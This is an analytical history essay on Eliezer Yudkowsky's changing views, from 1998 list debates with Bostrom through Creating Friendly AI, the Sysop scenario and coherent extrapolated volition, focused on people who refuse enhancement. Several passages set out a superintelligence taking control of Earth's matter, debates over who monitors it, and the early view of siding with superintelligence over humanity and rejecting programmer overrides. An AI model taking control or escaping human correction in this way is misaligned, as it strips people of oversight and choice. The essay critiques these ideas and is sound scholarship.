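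Two further messages raised problems for any plan to rely on a wiser mind. Finney asked what "better" means when each machine designs a better successor. IQ tests could measure improvement only up to a point, and he did not see how he could judge an intelligence greater than his own. Some machine along the way might develop a hobby and design its successors for the superhuman equivalent of anagrams. Vinge doubted that people would survive the change as themselves. In *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), another message that Hanson forwarded, he compared it to an embryo growing into a child. One might call the child an enhanced embryo, but he found it hard to see such a process as "us" moving along to better things.

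### What humans were owed

Yudkowsky had opened the two weeks by confessing that as a teenager he had wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite fictional worlds and build his own planet. The belief he adopted after discovering Vinge still suited him suspiciously well, since he was sure that the Powers would be ethical and took this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". His dedication to the Singularity was much the same whether the chance of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

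He thought a good philosophy should contradict its owner's wishes, since one that always agrees with them is probably a rationalisation. That is a reasonable precaution against wishful thinking, but it doesn't make an unwelcome conclusion more likely to be true, and he seems to have drawn some of his confidence from how painful he found the conclusion. In the comment he had written for Hanson, he warned readers that if it came down to humanity or the Singularity, he would side with the Singularity.

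Bostrom argued with Yudkowsky about this in December. He first challenged the assumption that nobody knows what is moral, writing that surely everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky would say only "at least 90% probability, not right", though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Bostrom then argued that if people know even a few moral truths, the survival of those now alive may matter morally, and it would then be right to delay the Singularity by a year if this greatly improved everyone's chances. Yudkowsky replied that if human survival really is the moral thing, superintelligences will see this for themselves. If morality turned out not to bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying.

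Bostrom saw that as the weak point. Clever people can be wicked, and a mind that recognises what is good may still not want to do it. He wanted to build in strong moral drives, along with a moral system that highly valued human survival.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called writing values into an AI "exactly the wrong answer", because people had no idea what would follow from any value they chose. An AI told to keep humans alive, with too rigid a definition of "human", might preserve them for billions of years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He gave such constraints a 1% chance of leading to paradise, and thought that even this would require banning human intelligence enhancement or constraining enhanced humans in the same way. This distrust of hand-written values was the best part of his case, and he never gave it up. It is also why the 2004 proposal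 has no list of moral rules.

Bostrom had said that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing small children to death, and that he was far more certain it was evil. This contradicts his own assumption that nobody knows what the objective morality is, because he then could not know that it forbids favouring humans.

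Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom, and that he would not vote for it. To guard against badly written values, he suggested a clause letting democratic decisions by "humans or human descendants" overrule the machine's other laws. He wrote that people who refused to upload might be a waste of resources, but that the universe has plenty, so "let's be generous". He also thought generosity was sensible insurance even by Yudkowsky's standards, in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

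Bostrom's democratic clause gave people the final say, which brought him closer to the later CEV than Yudkowsky was at the time. He also wanted the machine's moral system to place great value on people's "gradual metamorphoses into posthumans". That would have built enhancement into the machine's goals, with generosity towards people who refused it as an exception.

### Intelligence as sovereign

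Most Extropians wanted enhancement so that they could become posthuman themselves. Yudkowsky cared more that superhuman minds should exist, whoever they were. He told Finney during the 1998 discussion that he expected the Singularity to come from AI, because surgical enhancement took years and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. "We will not actually be the Singularity", he wrote. His next long statement, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), opens by stating that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", with no preference between the two.

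Yudkowsky's Singularitarian Principles explained why intelligence deserved this trust. The surviving version, from April 2001, mixes his old position with the one that replaced it. Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to bring it about. A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share everyone else's fate. Singularitarians could seek godhood only if it was available to everyone, and could expect the Singularity to exterminate humankind only if they expected to die too. Someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind was a "posthumanist" rather than a Singularitarian.

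He argued for what he called the sovereignty of intelligence under the heading "Intelligence". He said that a Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments people now have about morality, and that nearly everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got the answer wrong because nobody had yet invented the arguments they needed. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found. If humankind is too young to know the ultimate grounds for choosing, he wrote, "there's nothing left but the appreciation of intelligence".

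This is a good argument for humility. It gives people reason to think that they are wrong about something important and that a wiser mind would notice. But as Bostrom objected, it doesn't show that a wiser mind would act on what it noticed. It also doesn't show that the wiser mind has to be one other than ours.

The old position makes two assumptions about posthumans. The first is that a more intelligent being has more authority on moral questions simply because it is more intelligent, and the second is that existing humans have no special claim against it. Yudkowsky took the second to its extreme in a passage on the "Shiva-Singularity". He wrote that even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humankind, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, since dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. He added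 that no human being or institution had authority over Singularitarians, an attitude he credited to transhumanism and Extropianism. He inherited the Extropians' dislike of human authority but made an exception for superhuman intelligence. Max More, who had warned about gifts from superior forces, made no such exception.

Few others are on record as going this far. Bostrom and Fabulich rejected the argument outright. The Singularitarian list's charter excluded such questions, so members could support the project for entirely different reasons.

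### How he gave it up

Yudkowsky's view changed gradually, and he was partway through the change when he wrote the April 2001 text. He recalled there that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he still thought probably true. He had also been sure that such ethics would look like kindness and love, which he now marked as unknown. Things had become more complicated, he wrote, with "the invention of Friendly AI". He refused to hope for a paradise that went against the ultimate good. But if there was no ultimate good, he would choose the paradise, by which he meant endless growth "in mind, in intelligence, in strength of personality" for every human being.

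By June 2002 the fallback had become the main plan. Anand, a member of SL4, asked Yudkowsky what alternatives he had considered to a Friendly AI that serves people's volitions. Yudkowsky answered that his earlier, more informal model was a morality based on appreciating life, truth and joy. He had then asked himself whether everyone must value these things or whether people "may legitimately disagree". He thought they might, unless there was an objective morality, and gave the example of someone who says "I want to die". He noted in passing that the design could also handle an objective morality if there turned out to be one.

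This matters for people who refuse enhancement. On the 1998 view, a person who wants to stay human either is factually mistaken about value or happens to be right, and the wish itself carries no weight in either case. Once people can legitimately disagree about life, truth and joy, they can presumably also disagree about becoming posthuman.

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky called his earlier trust in superintelligence an error he had made at sixteen and faced at twenty. He was twenty for most of the year before he founded the Singularity Institute. On his website, he later labelled everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

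He gave the longest account in a series of blog posts in the autumn of 2008, now on LessWrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he retold the argument of "Eliezer1997", as he called his former self. If life has no meaning, that possibility cancels out. If it has one, humans probably cannot find it, so they need a superintelligence to do so. This matches the message of December 1998 almost step for step, although he dated it a year earlier. The 1996 version questions goals but does not include the cancellation. He now thought that he had confused an argument that would compel any possible mind with an argument about what is right, and that things can be right or wrong even if no argument of the first kind exists. In another post that year he asked why anyone should listen to an external morality that ordered people to kill babies.

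*Raised in Technophilia* is about Yudkowsky's upbringing. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century ago, the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle trade. Yudkowsky took a long time to consider that a technology's dangers might outweigh its benefits. His early writing supports this account. He repeated the joke about cars and saddles in the Singularitarian Principles, where he attacked people who wanted to suppress technology. In the same passage he predicted that nanotechnology would lead to a very short worldwide war, but he still opposed any ban and wanted to develop AI faster instead.

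Yudkowsky gave his critics less credit in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, which traces the change to a small inconsistency he noticed in his own thinking around 2000. Bostrom and Fabulich had pointed out much larger ones to him by March 1999. Their objections were close to those he later accepted, but his replies show no sign that they changed his mind. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes what did. He began to plan for the unlikely case that life had no objective meaning, telling himself that he was only improving the old strategy. The plan gave him a position to fall back on, and working on it made him think seriously about what values to give an AI. The April 2001 text, which holds a paradise in reserve, is what one would expect from someone thinking this way.

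*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky), also from 2008, gives a different account. He said there that he would follow something closer to the historical route to his views, and he began with an engineering problem, an AI instructed to "Do what I want". This leads to the worry that such a machine would change people's wants to make them easier to satisfy. The accounts are compatible if he stopped believing in objective morality first and took up the engineering problem second.

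### What he kept

Yudkowsky still expected the Singularity to be fast and wanted it soon. In April 2001 he argued that humankind's best chance of survival was to create it as quickly as possible, since someone would otherwise build a superweapon first. He also wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to be there when it came.

He also kept the argument from ignorance. The Neanderthal who lacks the necessary arguments reappears in 2004 as Fred the hunter-gatherer. Yudkowsky still thought that present people would get the answer wrong and that someone wiser should be consulted, but he had changed his mind about who that should be.

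CEV relies on the judgment of an improved version of ourselves, an idea that already had a small part in Yudkowsky's earlier position. He wrote in the Principles that if superintelligences broke humans up for spare atoms, perhaps they would be right, and people "enhanced to the point where we understood the issues" would agree and commit suicide. These enhanced people only confirm an answer that exists without them. CEV has no such answer for them to confirm, so the AI has to start from actual human beings. It therefore takes a refuser's wishes into account at the start, which the 1998 position did not, but the judgment that counts is still that of a wiser person than the refuser.

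## The 2001 design and its place for people who stay unenhanced

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to work out what should guide a superintelligence if nobody could count on an objective morality. He had planned a short addition to an existing paper, but by the time he posted the draft to the Extropians in April 2001, he had spent eight months on it and it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky, 2001).

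According to Yudkowsky's contents list, the definition of Friendliness takes up 8 of the document's 740 kilobytes, and his speculation about what the machine would do with the world takes up 10. Enhancement comes up throughout the speculation but hardly appears in the definition. Nearly all the rest concerns how to build a mind that can learn goals from people and correct those goals. Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that the programmers would get something wrong. His ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if all of them were mistaken about what that was.

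### Adding up humankind

The definition starts by dividing a person into three layers. The panhuman layer is the complex, evolved mental machinery that nearly everyone has (Yudkowsky put it at 99% of people or more). The Gaussian layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the level of an ability or the strength of an emotion. The personal layer holds beliefs and everything else that makes up an individual personality.

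The AI would base its morality on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and use nothing from the programmers' personalities. Yudkowsky meant this to make the result independent of who built the AI.

To get from one human's preferences to everyone's, he proposed superposing them. Each person's preference is like a cloud in a space of possible events, dense where an event satisfies the preference well and thin where it hardly does. The AI overlays everyone's clouds. If the preferences are much alike, the result is a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre, and anything squarely in the centre counts as grounded in humanity. Selfish preferences have no common centre because each favours a different person, but altruistic ones largely agree, so they build up. He compared selfish preferences to ordinary light and altruistic ones to a laser, in which the waves are in step.

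He gave no formula, but a simple sum shows the idea. Suppose each of *N* people gives everybody's welfare a weight of *a*, and gives their own an extra weight of *s*. Averaged over all of them, each person's welfare has a weight of

*a* + *s*/*N*.

With six billion people, the selfish term is tiny even if everyone cares a thousand times more about themselves than about a stranger. What remains of it is the same for everyone.

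Selfishness cancels out only because people favour different individuals. A bias that nearly everyone shares would build up just as altruism does. If most humans recoil from altered bodies, the superposition will amplify that reaction, as it will a common wish to live longer. Whether adding people up favours enhancement or refusal therefore depends on what the panhuman layer contains. Yudkowsky also intended the AI to learn the principles people use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency and treating everyone alike, and to use them to look for errors in its own morality. That might remove some shared prejudices, but people disagree about which of their reactions to enhancement are prejudices.

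The Gaussian layer includes something like enhancement. Where the AI judged an ability to be good, it would raise that ability from the human average to the top of the bell curve, or far past it. This changes the composite human from which the AI takes its morality, not any living person. CEV does much the same when it extrapolates people's wishes.

Yudkowsky tested the fairness of his method on two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. Splitting the difference would give the boy three quarters, which rewards him for demanding more. Yudkowsky thought that half each was the only fair division, and that fairness at this level is not open to compromise. If 95% of humankind agrees, it makes no difference that the remaining 5% each think it fairer to have the entire solar system for themselves. Each of them wants a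 different outcome, so their views don't combine into a larger bloc.

The example is persuasive because both children want the candy and neither has a better claim to it. It is less helpful for a child who wants no candy and asks only that nobody make him eat any. His wish takes nothing from the others, so there is no greed to cancel out, but it won't add up either if few of them share it. An adult who refuses enhancement is in a similar position, and may well refuse because of religious or other beliefs that belong to the personal layer. Yudkowsky doubted that anything in that layer mattered to the final outcome, but proposed a majority vote to settle anything that did.

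He also required the method to leave people little to fight over, so anything one person could gain or lose from the questions it left open had to be tiny compared with the benefit everyone would share. That benefit is enormous for someone who wants to live for ever. Someone who refuses enhancement would gain safety from violence and unwanted illness, but would have no use for much of the rest.

### Leaving it to the individual

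People who refuse enhancement get most of their protection from what Yudkowsky called volition-based Friendliness, his working assumption about how the AI should treat people. The AI must not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about them where it finds them. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute's short introduction, gives the example of an AI in a car factory. The AI paints cars in order to produce them and produces them because people want cars, and the work is Friendly because it fulfils that request.

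Yudkowsky often summed up the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He intended this for human readers, not as an instruction to a machine. The inclusion of stupidity reflects his transhumanist background, since few people would list it next to death. But the word "involuntary" limits the aim. Death would be wrong only if the person did not want to die. Likewise, someone who has turned down a real chance to become more intelligent is not involuntarily stupid. Max More had called such a choice stagnation, but the rule Yudkowsky wrote for the AI contains no judgment of it.

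He thought that handing the question of what is good back to individuals would simplify many moral disputes, though it would leave plenty to argue about. He took his example from Egan's *Diaspora*, whose software citizens live in communities called polises. A new mind becomes a citizen as soon as it is self-aware, and from then on nobody can intervene in it without its consent. The builders put this rule into the deepest level of the system, so it does not depend on custom or law. A citizen who goes mad may therefore suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to ask for help or even for death. Egan calls this the price of autonomy, "an inalienable right to madness and suffering".

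Yudkowsky said that this passage had affected all his thinking about the Singularity, and he quoted it a second time with his own questions added. He asked how to define consent and the moment when a mind becomes aware of itself, whether the citizen had seen the madness coming, and why he had not authorised help in advance. These questions show that "respect what people want" is an incomplete instruction, because someone has to decide which of a person's wishes count when they conflict, or when the person can no longer form any. Under CEV, that depends on what a better-informed version of the person would want. In 2001 Yudkowsky was still looking for consent that the actual person had given.

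He took from Egan the idea that physical surroundings could enforce consent, and the picture of a society of uploads. But he said most of the novel was probably wrong, and complained that all its characters were still far too human.

Respect for each person's will was also provisional, and Yudkowsky called his descriptions of it "interim results". The AI would start with volition-based Friendliness and keep to it while working out its final morality, which might rest on something else. He expected individual volition to remain the main consideration, and perhaps the only one, but added that nobody could be sure of the true nature of ethics. Someone who refused enhancement therefore had a starting rule and a favourable forecast under the 2001 design, which was still more than they had in 2004, when Yudkowsky gave up the individual guarantee.

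### The Sysop scenario

Yudkowsky expected the first AI able to improve itself to become superintelligent very quickly and to have almost unlimited physical power. He called it the Transition Guide, because its task was to bring humankind safely through the Singularity. He thought events would probably go like this:

1. The AI develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
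3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or with whatever smaller machines physics allows.
4. Everyone alive receives an offer. They can upload and have a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay behind on Old Earth, perhaps only for as long as they need to think about it.

The offer would cost nothing, since an AI with nanotechnology has no interest in anyone's money.

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a computer system. Yudkowsky described the Sysop as something between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. People could do as they liked with their own matter and ask the Sysop for almost anything, including superintelligence, but nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without explicit permission. Someone who tried to turn a piece of his property into a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house would get an error message. Yudkowsky thought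 this picture childish and used it only to show that a Sysop need not meddle. The Sysop would also refuse a request to upload or upgrade someone against that person's will.

People are free to refuse uploading, but by the time anyone asks them, the Sysop already controls the matter around them, and they have no say in whether to have a Sysop.

Yudkowsky wanted a single underlying system because of what he saw as a hole in *Diaspora*. Egan never explains why all the polises are peaceful, as if being free, immortal and rich were enough to end war. If attack is easier than defence at the limits of technology, Yudkowsky reasoned, a single aggressive polis can destroy the others, and with enough polises there will sooner or later be one. If each new polis has a chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that *n* polises include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than 1% when *p* is 1% and there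 are 500 polises. If defence is easier, an aggressor can do little, but nobody can stop rulers who create trillions of minds within their own polis in order to torture them. He concluded that in either case the underlying system has to forbid such things everywhere.

This is a good argument against letting every AI set up its own state, provided the chance of a bad one stays roughly constant and the decent polises can't cooperate to stop it. A single Sysop replaces many small risks with one large one, since nothing outside it could correct a serious mistake. Yudkowsky accepted this and concluded that the builders had to get the AI right the first time.

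### Pedestrians

He called the future he hoped for "apotheosis", meaning the best world that the laws of physics and individual rights allow. He promised it would bring endless growth for every human being, in almost the same words he had used in the Singularitarian Principles. He saw no ethical or physical boundary that would keep humanity as it is. He had never heard a good argument that pain and death are good, and said that people who think pain is necessary for growth have been "living on Earth too long".

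Three pages later, Yudkowsky provided for "pedestrians", people who choose to keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. In a message to the Extropians that August, he credited the word to "Debbie the Rocketeer", who had suggested it to him the previous September. The published text gives the name as "Roboteer".

Yudkowsky liked the word "pedestrians" because it suggested people who are slow and walk through rain and snow while sensible people travel in air-conditioned cars, but who have rights even if they lack technology. "You can't just run them over," he added. He wondered whether Old Earth might become a reserve for them, as it is in Egan's *Diaspora*, where a few biological humans remain on the planet. Some of them have changed their genes. The others, called "statics", are about the only people in the book that someone from today could shake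 hands with. Yudkowsky called his version "The Old Earth Refuge for the Willfully Human" and said it would exist only if people wanted it.

He also wrote that it would seem fair to let the Earth be "the inheritance of the meek" if the fraction of humankind that stays behind is at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the solar system's mass. He did not work out how many people that would be. The Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass, nearly all of which is in the Sun, and three millionths of six billion people is about 18,000. If one counts only the planets, the number is about 13 million.

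The more people refuse to upload, the smaller each one's share of the Earth would be. If half of humankind stayed, three billion people would share one planet while the other three billion divided everything else, about 330,000 times as much mass. As worded, the offer gives the six-billionth share only to people who upload. In a footnote, though, Yudkowsky divided the mass among all six billion people alive at the Singularity, which suggests that those who stay would keep their part. Even without it, they might not notice the lack for a long time, because people today live on far less than one Earth each. But they would depend entirely on the Sysop to protect them from neighbours with vastly greater resources.

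They would not be free of the Sysop either. It would stay on Earth, unobtrusively he hoped, to prevent anyone there from setting up a polis for torturing people, trying to absorb the other refugees, or using a home computer to create an AI that could suffer. Most pedestrians would never run into these modest limits, but a person who objects to living under a superintelligence, and not merely to being enhanced, still has nowhere to go. The plan also does not settle what happens to children born on Old Earth, since the offer goes to people alive at the time and these children would not have made their parents' choice to refuse it.

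Yudkowsky was less polite about "Luddites", a word that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He predicted that when an AI first refused on principle to help advertise cigarettes, the Luddites would "scream their heads off" rather than be grateful for technology with a conscience. He applied the word both to people who want to stop a technology for everybody and to the biological humans who might remain on Earth. Using one word for both blurs an important difference, since only the first group interferes with anyone else's choice.

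He held these people in contempt, but he did not make that opinion an instruction to the AI, and he wanted the AI to be able to overrule him. He wrote that the Transition Guide would need enough philosophy to decide whether he, the Luddites, or everyone was massively wrong. It might also conclude that this didn't matter because such decisions are up to each individual.

Not everyone on the list assumed that they would be among the enhanced. In remarks that Yudkowsky quoted, the Australian writer Damien Broderick joked that the list's members might turn out to be the pedestrians, which would suit people who still used Word 97.

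Yudkowsky did expect people to change their minds. In December 2001 he wrote that someone who planned to spend the next million years waterskiing had missed the point of intelligence enhancement, and would almost certainly drop the plan once the alternatives became clearer. The same day, he wrote that perhaps everyone could safely have unrestricted technology, even people who had refused enhancement and kept their original emotions. If not, a Sysop would be one solution. It would therefore protect posthumans from unenhanced people, as well as protecting unenhanced people from posthumans.

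### The argument over central control

Bill Hibbard criticised the underlying theory of Friendliness in *SIAI critique*, but much of the opposition on the Extropians list was to the Sysop, an idea Yudkowsky had been defending there since at least March 2000. A member called den Otter, who would have preferred to upload himself, asked "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that most members would be appalled if a government proposed to give everybody an implant to stop them harming each other, and asked why it should be acceptable for a superintelligence to do the same.

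Yudkowsky replied that humans make bad rulers because evolution has made them corruptible. Transhumanists distrust governments because of how governments have behaved, he argued, but that history isn't evidence about a mind without the instincts that corrupt humans. He presented the Sysop as a peace treaty. In his view, a thousand uploads who couldn't trust each other would need something to keep the peace, and no human could do it. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one.

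The point about corruption is fair, but an honest ruler can still be mistaken. In March 2001 another member, Jim Fehlinger, worried about how long the arrangement was supposed to last. He thought the Sysop would have to keep growing to out-think any group of its clients, and over an eternity it might change in ways nobody foresaw. He was answering Yudkowsky's standing challenge to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop would not allow. Fehlinger suggested leaving, and asked whether a person, two friends, or everybody together could go off into a universe of their own and abandon the Sysop for good.

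Yudkowsky answered that nobody would program the AI to be a Sysop. It would take on the role only because it judged this best, and would give it up if the arrangement failed. People could then leave, though their leaving might bring torture back into the world. This lets people leave after a catastrophe but not in ordinary times, so Fehlinger had arguably met the challenge. The challenge was also slanted, because Yudkowsky ruled out intangible answers such as having full control of one's own nanobots, and More's objection to being ruled was intangible in the same way.

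That May, Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky that a great many people, Extropians among them, were uneasy about a Sysop coming to save everyone. The idea seemed dangerous and too pat to her. He answered with a passage from his draft that distinguished physical power from social power. He argued that an AI that improves itself fast enough will have absolute physical power whether anyone likes it or not, but will not necessarily exercise absolute social power like a dictator. It could never use its power, in which case it might as well not exist as far as people were concerned, or it could use it only in ways that nobody would find obnoxious.

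The distinction answers those who assumed that a powerful machine must be bossy, but it does not answer den Otter, who had said that it is never a good idea to be completely at something's mercy. Even if the power people live under leaves them alone, they still depend on it continuing to do so.

Sandberg, who had defended the right not to be modified that June, raised a different problem in August. He called the Sysop an enlightened despot in a new science-fiction setting. He argued that such rulers fail because they need accurate information about everyone's preferences. A machine with this information would have to process about as much as all of society does, and grow whenever society became more complex. Sandberg concluded that either people's growth must stop or society would spend most of its resources watching itself. He also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning no finite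 computation could tell whether they were dangerous. He preferred a messy, evolving world in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures.

Brian Atkins, who had helped found the Singularity Institute, compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things but puts no limit on what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory, and that it could examine each new thing once and remember the result. He called Sandberg's alternative a gamble and said he would dislike even a disaster that killed only 100,000 people.

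Neither Atkins nor Sandberg settled the question. A crowd of simple agents can be harder to predict than its cleverest member, so Atkins probably underestimated the task. But Sandberg's argument applies less to a guard who only has to block certain acts than to a planner who tries to give people what they want. It applies more strongly to CEV, which depends on knowing people's wishes in detail.

Atkins also told Sandberg that the Institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website months before and now spoke of a Transition Guide. This was partly a change in presentation, since the book the Institute published in June still included the scenario, but the argument had changed too. In March 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted people to build a Sysop deliberately and as fast as possible, whereas by 2001 he was calling the scenario a forecast. *Creating Friendly AI* says that the programmers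 do not get to decide whether a Sysop is a good idea. It describes a Sysop as only a means, and says that if someone showed that the dangers were imaginary or that a Sysop would not help, Yudkowsky's reason for expecting one would disappear. By December he had shortened this to "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said the scenario was useful only for showing that no known unsolvable problem stood between humankind and the Singularity.

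This describes the design accurately, since it contains no instruction to build a Sysop, but it is weaker as a defence of the builders. People who start a machine that they expect to take control of the solar system bear some responsibility if it does, even if the machine makes the decision. Brian Atkins had assured Jeff Bone, a sympathetic critic on SL4, that an AI that stayed Friendly would not turn itself into anything not worth the risks. Bone objected that month that this was close to a tautology. Atkins had also said that a Sysop was about creating the most perfect universe possible, and Bone doubted that anyone could define this in a way that everybody would accept. He pointed to the loss of civil liberties since the attacks of 11 September as a reminder of what people give up when they are afraid.

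Broderick had tried other names for the Sysop, including Custodian and Steward, but thought the idea "rather offensive" whatever it was called. Robert Bradbury, who described himself as a romantic Extropian, objected that people's development would depend on an overlord's willingness to grant favours. Yudkowsky replied that Bradbury was imagining a tribal chief, who hands out favours to get something in return or because he enjoys meddling. He said that anyone could rewire their own neurons without help under a Sysop, though he didn't recommend it. He then wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," saying that he could not explain the idea to a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders".

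Yudkowsky was still defending the Sysop in May 2002, though without enthusiasm, when he answered someone who called it a despot. He said that its purpose was to keep constraints on people's behaviour to a minimum. Without it, as he understood the alternative, everyone would have to grab matter and expand as fast as possible just to stay in the race, which would constrain them far more. For pedestrians, this may be the best argument in favour of a Sysop, because they would be the first to lose such a race and would need someone strong enough to enforce their right to stay human against posthumans.

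In June, Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whoever exercised them. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between making it impossible for someone to shoot him and threatening that person with life in prison, except that prevention works better and causes less fear. But he called it "entirely evil" to adjust people's minds so that they would never think of the crime. Unlike the laws of physics, the Sysop's rules would be chosen by someone or something. Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI learn from people how to judge moral arguments. If Leitl's objection was sound and he could explain it to other humans, a Friendly AI ought to be able to recognize that too.

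## How the proposal idealises one person

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn from people how to judge moral arguments, but by 2004 he wanted it to predict what each person would conclude after much more learning and thought. Four clauses of the CEV formula describe how to change the model of a single person. The AI should suppose that the person knew more, thought faster and was more the person they wished to be, and should extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". The remaining clauses are about people growing up together and where their wishes agree.

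Christian Rovner asked whether the AI would look for trends in the wishes of past and present humans and extend them. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a detailed model of each mind. The ideal result would be what happened if somebody performed a set of "upgrades" on your mind by adding new knowledge, having you sit and think for a year, and seeing what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The AI would only calculate an approximation of this.

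### Distance, spread and muddle

Predictions of this kind become less reliable the further they extend. Yudkowsky proposed three ways to measure this problem, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace with something more elegant.

Spread is the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on quantum chance, on facts the AI lacks or on a calculation too large to finish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want a banana once he had it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

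Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he or she is today. It also covers how firm the steps were that led there. Yudkowsky marked four points on the scale:

- Ground zero is what the person actually decides.
- At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained.
- At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious.
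- At long distance, the person would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible", which is different from finding it outrageous.

How hard an extrapolation is to explain is separate from how certain its steps are. A theorem may take ten years to explain although every step is certain, while a guess about someone's taste in music takes one sentence and may be wrong. The certainty of each step matters because errors accumulate. If an extrapolation has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% a step, it is about 35%.

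Yudkowsky wanted people to extrapolate each other's volitions only a short distance, because they predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is deadly, and then grants it because Fred insists, has done something close to murder.

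He had defended the Sysop similarly, arguing that the usual reasons for distrusting rulers are reasons for distrusting humans. But the genie example supports less than it seems to. Fred is asking for something dangerous, and the genie could protect him by doing nothing, whereas a person who refuses enhancement is asking others to do nothing. The rule for humans would make that refusal final once the person had heard the arguments, but under CEV the AI starts extrapolating from it.

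### More knowledge and more neurons

"Knew more" is the easiest clause to defend because, as with Fred and the diamond, the AI corrects a belief without changing the person's goal.

Philosophers have disputed why better-informed desires should count for more. David Enoch gave the example of a watch, which we clean to make it more accurate because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If a person's good depends only on what he or she desires, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to be more accurate about. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) replied that they can be more accurate about what the option would be like to live with. Someone who wants a thing because of a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want that thing. Ice-cream tasters cleanse their palates to taste each flavour properly, and nobody has to decide beforehand which flavour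 should win. Sobel's answer is a good one, and it fits the diamond example exactly.

To explain "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, that person would see and prefer a simpler way, using three ropes and a teddy bear. Here the AI adds only time to think, which anyone might have had. Yudkowsky then "arbitrarily" declares that the phrase also covers thinking smarter, with existing mental processes extended to use "more computing power, more neurons, et cetera". This makes enhancement in the transhumanists' sense part of the procedure, since no one can yet add neurons at will. The AI would enhance only its model of the person, and Yudkowsky added that the less people understand the result, the greater its distance from them.

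A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, went further, describing people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and have better self-control or "self-modification ability".

Sobel's defence covers only part of this. It justifies extra intelligence only where a person needs it to form an accurate idea of the options. A person does not need it to understand a banana but may need it to understand a posthuman way of life, which was the point of Bostrom's argument from Lewis.

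The fifty years of growing up also involve a smaller assumption that Yudkowsky does not discuss, which is that the person does not decline with age. Fifty more years would take a woman of twenty to seventy, but they would take a man of eighty to 130, an age no human has ever reached, so the AI would have to leave ageing out of its model or consult someone senile or dead. A designer probably has no alternative to leaving it out, but everyone's adviser is then spared the decline that Yudkowsky hated and that some people accept as part of life.

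Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI extrapolates far enough, "we may end up with a Power", the kind of mind he had trusted in 1996 but was now wary of taking orders from. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thought this was a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. In his view, distant selves should be able to stop something people will regret, but should need much stronger grounds to require people to do anything.

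This seems to protect refusers, because "become posthuman" is a positive demand, but the protection depends on what counts as doing nothing. A woman whose memory is failing will change whether or not anyone acts, and a distant self could describe treatment as stopping a loss. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt whether these rules belonged in the initial dynamic.

### "Human" and "humane"

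The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", changes motives. Yudkowsky took it that everyone would alter some part of themselves if they could. In his main example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI then examines Fred's mind:

1. It finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. He hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
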